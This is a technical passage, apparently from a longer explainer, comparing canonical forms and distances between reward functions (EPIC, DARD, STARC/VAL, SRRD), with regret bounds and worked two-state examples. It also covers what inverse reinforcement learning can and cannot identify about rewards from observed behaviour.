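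Their rule avoids the problem by leaving A→A out of the graph, so the calculation uses no invented number. With unit weights on the other three transitions, the representative is 1/14 for A→B, 1/7 for B→A and −3/14 for B→B.

Gleave and colleagues included impossible transitions on purpose, because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment, for example if a wall comes down. Two reward functions that agree everywhere the agent can go today might then lead to different behaviour. They advise sampling plausible transitions when EPIC later compares the canonical forms, since a very broad distribution wastes weight on moves like teleporting, but the canonical forms still average over independently drawn pairs of states.

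The reply is weaker when the reward function comes from data. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function has never seen anything similar, so its value there is likely to be arbitrary. They accept that EPIC's approach makes it robust to changes in the dynamics, but they propose drawing next states from a model of the environment instead. Their form, called DARD, is

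R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')],

where S' is a possible successor of s and S'' a possible successor of s'. The last term still pairs S' with S'', and the agent may be unable to go from one to the other. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such pairs are much closer to realistic transitions than EPIC's.

In the two-state graph, DARD values can depend on the reward of an impossible transition. Suppose A always leads to B, while B leads to A or B with equal probability. For the step B→B, both S' and S'' are successors of B, so a quarter of the time the last term uses the reward of A→A, which can't occur. Changing that reward from 0 to 1 moves the DARD value of B→B from −0.125 to −0.25.

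DARD can also move a reward function out of its equivalence class, as Jenner et al. and Skalse et al. point out. In this example, with an invented reward of 0, it adds −1 to A→B, 0.25 to B→A and −0.125 to B→B. The added rewards give a return of −0.25 on the round trip from B through A, but −0.1875 on two steps of staying in B. Because these returns differ, the added rewards have nonzero curl and cannot be a gradient.

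*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) points out that if an agent on a grid can only step to neighbouring squares, its data cover few of the transitions that EPIC averages over. The rewards for the other transitions may be undefined, which distorts the canonical form.

EPIC's approach is reasonable for a hand-written reward function with sensible values everywhere, especially if the dynamics might change a lot. If the reward function is learned, however, the averages over impossible transitions may be mostly noise. A transition graph allows a compromise, since a designer can include the transitions that would be possible if a wall were missing and still exclude teleportation. The reward function then has to be reliable on those extra transitions, so the designer may need to collect data on them.

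### What the divergence-free rule costs

The representative depends on the transition weights. If A→A is possible and we triple its weight, the naive bonus's representative is −0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 instead of −0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1. (The state weights make no difference, since they rescale the divergence without changing where it is zero.) EPIC's representative similarly depends on its two distributions. Equal weights may be a natural choice on a finite graph, but in a continuous space "equal" depends on the units. For example, a uniform distribution over a car's speed is not uniform over its kinetic energy.

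Computing C(R) also means solving a linear system with one unknown per state, while EPIC only needs averages, which one can estimate from samples. On a complete graph with the product weights from above, the system does have an explicit solution. If n(s) is the mean incoming reward at s, the potential is

Φ(s) = [γn(s) − m(s) − 2γM/(1 − γ)] / (1 + γ²).

But this brings back the impossible transitions the rule was meant to avoid. In a large environment, one could instead train a neural network to find the potential that minimises the average squared reward, much as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* does with other objectives. Jenner and colleagues report no experiments, but Skalse and colleagues later tested a minimum-norm form on small random MDPs.

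Infinite state spaces need extra conditions, which Jenner and colleagues give in an appendix. Integrals replace the sums, and potentials and rewards must be square-integrable. The weight of the transitions into or out of any set of states must be at most a constant times the weight of the set. This bound guarantees that the divergence exists, but not that every reward function splits into a gradient and a divergence-free part, because a sequence of gradients might converge to something that is not a gradient.

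To exclude this, they assume that γ is below 1 and that the transitions which start and end in the same set have at least a fixed fraction of the set's weight. This is a continuous version of giving every state a loop, and it is demanding. If random noise spreads the next state smoothly over a continuous range, the chance of landing back in a small set shrinks with the size of the set, and the condition fails. The authors expect weaker conditions to suffice, and one is easy to find. Suppose that for every set of states, the transitions out of it and the transitions into it both have the same total weight as the set itself, as they do when the weights are long-run visiting frequencies. The triangle inequality then gives

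‖grad Φ‖ ≥ (1 − γ)‖Φ‖,

and a lower bound of this kind is all that their proof needs.

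## Reward distances and what behaviour can reveal

Measuring the distance between two reward functions is easy once they are in canonical form, but deciding which differences should count is harder. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has the same problem because no amount of observation can distinguish reward functions that lead to identical behaviour.

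### The EPIC distance

The usual way to check a learned reward function is to train an agent on it and see how well the agent does. This is slow, and if the agent does badly, either the reward function or the training could be the cause. The agent can also do well even when the reward function is wrong. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks C above B. The agent still goes to A, so the mistake goes unnoticed until A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C, the worst option.

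EPIC compares the reward functions directly. It puts both into its canonical form, draws transitions from a chosen "coverage distribution", and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly opposed ones. Equivalent reward functions have distance 0 because the canonical form removes shaping and positive scaling doesn't change the correlation.

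On the earlier two-state graph with γ = ½, a bonus of 1 for the step A→B and a bonus of 1 for the step B→A have a raw correlation of −⅓ over the four transitions, because no step earns both. Their canonical forms are (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125) and (−0.125, 0.125, 0.375, −0.375), which have a correlation of 0.6, so the EPIC distance is about 0.45. The higher correlation makes sense because steps from A to B and from B to A alternate on any path, so the bonuses differ only in timing. An agent that can choose its next state should alternate between A and B under either bonus.

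Gleave and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward function. If R is the true reward function and R̂ the learned one, the regret under R of a policy that is optimal for R̂ is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ).

The constant K reflects how well the coverage distribution covers the agents' behaviour. At every time step, K times the coverage probability of a transition must be at least the probability that an optimal policy for R or R̂ makes that transition. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that one of these policies makes, no K satisfies this condition and the bound fails.

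The bound is very loose in practice. Suppose the ten-by-ten grid has four actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of 1 or −1, and uniform coverage of all 40,000 transitions. An agent that starts in a fixed square and moves reliably makes its first transition with probability 1, so K must be 40,000. The bound is then at least 6.4 million times D. Since no policy can lose more than 20, the bound rules anything out only if D is below about 0.000003. Restricting the coverage to the 1,840 transitions that don't involve teleporting lowers K to 1,840, but D must still be tiny. The theorem is more useful for showing that regret goes to zero as D does, under any dynamics that the coverage distribution covers.

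There is no matching lower bound, and Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could provide one for every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, and the reward does not depend on the action, then all policies have the same return and regret is always zero.

### When the dynamics are known

If the transition probabilities are known, many more differences between reward functions no longer matter. Suppose a slot machine wins with probability 0.3. Paying 1 for a win and 0 for a loss has the same expected value as paying 0.3 either way, so replacing one with the other doesn't change any policy's expected return. This is an example of S'-redistribution, which changes the rewards of possible next states but keeps each state-action pair's expected reward the same. It can also change the reward of an impossible transition by any amount.

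Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that, in a fixed environment where every state is reachable, two reward functions order all policies the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution. With 32 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 entries. S'-redistribution accounts for 3,968 dimensions and shaping for 32, which leaves 96 that affect how policies compare, including the reward's overall scale. A distance that removes only shaping can therefore consist mostly of differences that have no effect on behaviour.

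The STARC distances, which Skalse and colleagues developed with Gleave and Jenner among the authors, remove both. Each one puts the reward functions into a canonical form without shaping or redistribution, divides by a norm to remove the scale, and then measures how far apart the results are. Their most practical canonical form is the one built from the value function V of a fixed policy, called Value-Adjusted Levelling or VAL. It replaces the reward for action a in state s by

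E[R(s,a,S') + γV(S') − V(s)],

where the average is over the next state S' under the known dynamics. This is the quantity that reinforcement learning calls the advantage of a in s: how much better it is to take a now and then follow the policy than to follow the policy from the start.

STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on regret. The range of R₁ is the difference in return between its best and worst policies. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ loses, as measured by R₁, at most U times the range times the distance between R₁ and R₂. There is always some such switch that loses at least L times the range times the distance. The constants U and L depend on the environment but not on the reward functions, and the theorems don't give values for them. For a fixed environment, any two distances with both guarantees agree up to constant factors.

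EPIC has no bound of this kind, because a large shared redistribution can make the distance small even when two rewards differ, by a small amount, on everything the agent controls. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions, x and y, each leading to A or B with equal probability. Let R₁ give 1 for arriving in A and −1 for arriving in B, plus 0.01 for choosing x and −0.01 for choosing y. Let R₂ be the same with the signs of the two action rewards swapped. The agent cannot influence where it arrives, so only the action rewards matter, and the best policy under R₁ is the worst under R₂. Yet with uniform distributions the EPIC distance is only about 0.01. Shrinking the action rewards brings it as close to 0 as we like, while the regret stays at 100% of the range. VAL averages out the arrival rewards, which leaves two exactly opposed reward functions.

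The bound of Gleave and colleagues still holds here, because it measures loss relative to the size of R₁, and by that measure the agent in the example loses little. But the agent loses as much as it possibly could. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should be compared with this maximum possible loss, and it is hard to disagree if the environment is fixed.

EPIC's defenders can reply that it was not designed for a fixed environment. If the agent in the example later gained some control over where it arrives, R₁ and R₂ would mostly agree, and their small EPIC distance would be appropriate. Skalse and colleagues answer that one can compute a STARC distance using the dynamics of the environment where the agent will be used, and that VAL needs only samples from that environment. Both require access to the environment in advance.

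EPIC isn't a perfect measure across all environments either. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for a win on a slot machine and 0.1 for a loss, another gives 0.1 for a win and 1 for a loss, and both give 0 otherwise. Whatever the odds of winning, both rank policies by how often and how early they pull the lever. The EPIC distance between the two functions is still positive, because they differ by more than shaping and scaling.

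DARD, Wulfe and colleagues' distance, applies the same Pearson distance after its own transformation, which uses the dynamics but does not remove S'-redistribution. It comes with no regret bound. Skalse and colleagues show that it also depends on impossible transitions, so two reward functions can have a positive DARD distance even if they agree on every transition the agent can make.

### How well the distances predict regret

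Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances, made by combining different canonical forms and norms, on random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. Their dynamics were sparse, so each action could lead to only about five states. Two independent random reward functions are nearly always almost orthogonal, so the researchers also created closer pairs by interpolating between them in 16 steps. This gave 49,152 pairs in total. For each pair they found the optimal policies, measured the regret in both directions as a fraction of the range, and correlated it with each distance. With the ordinary L₂ norm throughout, the results were:

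| Canonical form | What it removes | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.618 |
| EPIC | Shaping | 0.778 |
| MinimalPotential | Shaping | 0.778 |
| DARD | Shaping | 0.782 |
| VAL | Shaping and S'-redistribution | 0.856 |

MinimalPotential picks the reward function with the smallest norm among all those that shaping can produce from the original. With the L₂ norm, this is the divergence-free representative of Jenner and colleagues, with equal weights on all 4,096 transitions, although the STARC paper does not mention the connection. MinimalPotential tied with EPIC, as expected, because both rules correct each reward using averages over many transitions. For independent random rewards, those averages are close to zero once the shaping is removed, so the two canonical forms differ by less than a tenth of a typical reward. The experiment also gave impossible transitions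 full weight in MinimalPotential, so it did not test the main advantage of Jenner and colleagues' 2022 rule, the option to leave them out.

The choice of norm also mattered. VAL scored 0.873 with the L₁ norm, while EPIC fell to 0.052 with one combination of norms. The highest score, 0.876, came from a variant of VAL that removes only shaping but weights transitions by their probability when measuring the distance. This weighting already excludes impossible transitions, and excluding them may be most of what removing S'-redistribution achieves in these environments.

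The test suits STARC because it keeps the dynamics fixed and measures regret relative to the range. It gives little evidence of how well the distances would work if the dynamics changed. VAL is also less accurate when it is estimated from samples. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly, with 1.26 for a function with an extra, less important target, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the negated original.

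Nyanhongo and colleagues object to how much computation VAL needs. Computing a value function usually takes many iterations, or a neural network in a large environment, and they argue that this partly defeats the purpose of comparing reward functions without training agents. VAL only has to evaluate one fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, which is easier than finding a good policy, but it has to repeat this evaluation for every reward function.

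Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), uses only averages over sampled transitions, like EPIC. It adds further averages to the canonical form to handle data that cover only a small part of the possible transitions. They tested it in settings from gridworlds to StarCraft II and the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. One test used the distances to identify which agent a learned reward function came from, and SRRD grouped reward functions from the same agent better than the earlier sampling-based distances did.

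### What a policy reveals

If an agent always takes the best action, its behaviour reveals very little about its rewards, since a reward of 0 everywhere would make the same behaviour optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a more informative agent, which maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its choice at each step. Such an agent takes every action with some probability and prefers better actions by a definite margin:

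π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ).

Here v(s) is the optimal value of state s, including the entropy bonus, and Q(s,a) is the expected reward f(s,a) plus γE[v(s')]. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

Watching the agent for long enough reveals π and the transition probabilities, but not v. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v, the formula gives a reward function under which the observed policy is optimal and has value function v. The unknown part of the reward, v(s) − γE[v(s')], is the gradient of the potential −v, averaged over next states.

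For example, let λ = 1 and γ = ½ on the two-state graph, and suppose that the agent chooses its next state. From A it goes to B 80% of the time, and from B it goes to either state equally often. Two of the reward functions that fit are:

| Step | Probability | Reward if v = 0 everywhere | Reward if v(A) = 0, v(B) = 2.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→A | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| A→B | 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
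| B→A | 0.5 | −0.69 | 2.08 |
| B→B | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

Under the first reward function, the agent prefers B because the step there gives a higher reward. Under the second, both steps from A give the same reward, and the agent goes to B for the rewards available afterwards. We cannot tell from its behaviour whether it chose B for an immediate reward or a future one.

Observing a second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor can distinguish the two reward functions. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next step, so it goes from A to B 80% of the time under the first reward function but only 50% under the second. In general, each agent's policy gives one equation per state and action, and the only unknowns are the two value functions. If the equations are independent enough, a condition that Cao and colleagues call "value-distinguishing", they determine the reward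 function up to an added constant. Observing behaviour in a second environment with different transition probabilities can also determine it. If the two discount factors or environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies lead to large errors in the reward.

A single agent with a deadline may also be enough. On the last step it has no future rewards to consider, except a final reward that the theorem takes as known, so it behaves like the agent with γ = 0. A deadline of d + 1 steps suffices if the dynamics are deterministic and the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state from there in at most d steps. These proofs assume finitely many states and actions, but Cao and colleagues expect most of the results to carry over to continuous spaces.

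Jenner and colleagues' 2022 paper describes the geometry, in which the gradients form a subspace and a rule such as zero divergence picks one point from each equivalence class. It doesn't prove any theorem about identifiability. Inverse reinforcement learning also has to pick a point. Cao and colleagues note that many methods based on maximum entropy implicitly set v to a constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent is short-sighted. When the dynamics are known, the subspace that behaviour cannot reveal also includes S'-redistribution. Projecting out this whole subspace gives the smallest-norm STARC form, which Skalse and colleagues left out of their experiment because it required too much computation.

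### Other data and new environments

Cao and colleagues' reward depends only on the state and action, which hides the effect of S'-redistribution. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let it depend on the next state as well, and work out what unlimited data of various kinds would leave undetermined in a fixed environment:

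| Data | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A noisy-rational policy | Shaping and S'-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions |

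Under the first row, one can choose any function Ψ as the new optimal values, make every optimal action achieve Ψ exactly, and make every other action fall short by any positive amount. A noisy-rational agent, such as the one Cao and colleagues study, reveals those shortfalls by how often it makes each mistake.

Comparisons reveal more because they can isolate parts of a trajectory. Shaping changes the return from a starting state s₀ by −Φ(s₀), so it cannot affect comparisons between whole trajectories if all starting states have the same potential. But a fragment can be as short as one step, and comparing that step with an empty fragment reveals the step's reward.

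Noise in a judge's choices makes comparisons more informative. A judge who always picks the better of two fragments reveals only which is better, so doubling all the rewards would not change the choices. If the judge errs more often when the fragments are close in reward, the error rate also reveals the size of the gap. Inferring the gap requires knowing exactly how the error rate depends on it, and real people are unlikely to follow such a formula precisely.

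Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward function is only used to find an optimal policy in the same environment, but it can be disastrous in a new one. Suppose the true reward for the earlier slot machine, which wins with probability 0.3, is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A reward of −23.7 for a win and 10.6 for a loss also averages about 0.3, so we cannot tell from a policy which is right. If the probability of winning rises to 0.6, the true expected reward becomes 0.6, but the other function gives about −10. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any expected rewards we choose, some reward function that fits the original data perfectly will produce them wherever the new dynamics differ from the old.

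Observing behaviour in a second environment is of limited use when the reward depends on the next state. Cao and colleagues' theorem requires both agents to have the same expected reward f(s,a), but with such a reward, changing the dynamics usually changes f. Changing only the discount factor keeps f the same, but still leaves S'-redistribution undetermined.

All of these results also assume exponential discounting, whereas *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points to a large body of evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Shaping then takes a different form. If a reward at time t has weight d(t), the term that telescopes is

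(d(t+1)/d(t))·Φ(s') − Φ(s).

Exponential discounting multiplies the weight on reward by γ at every step. With hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t), the multiplier is ½ on the first step, ⅔ on the second and ¾ on the third, so a shaping term that stays the same over time no longer cancels along the path.
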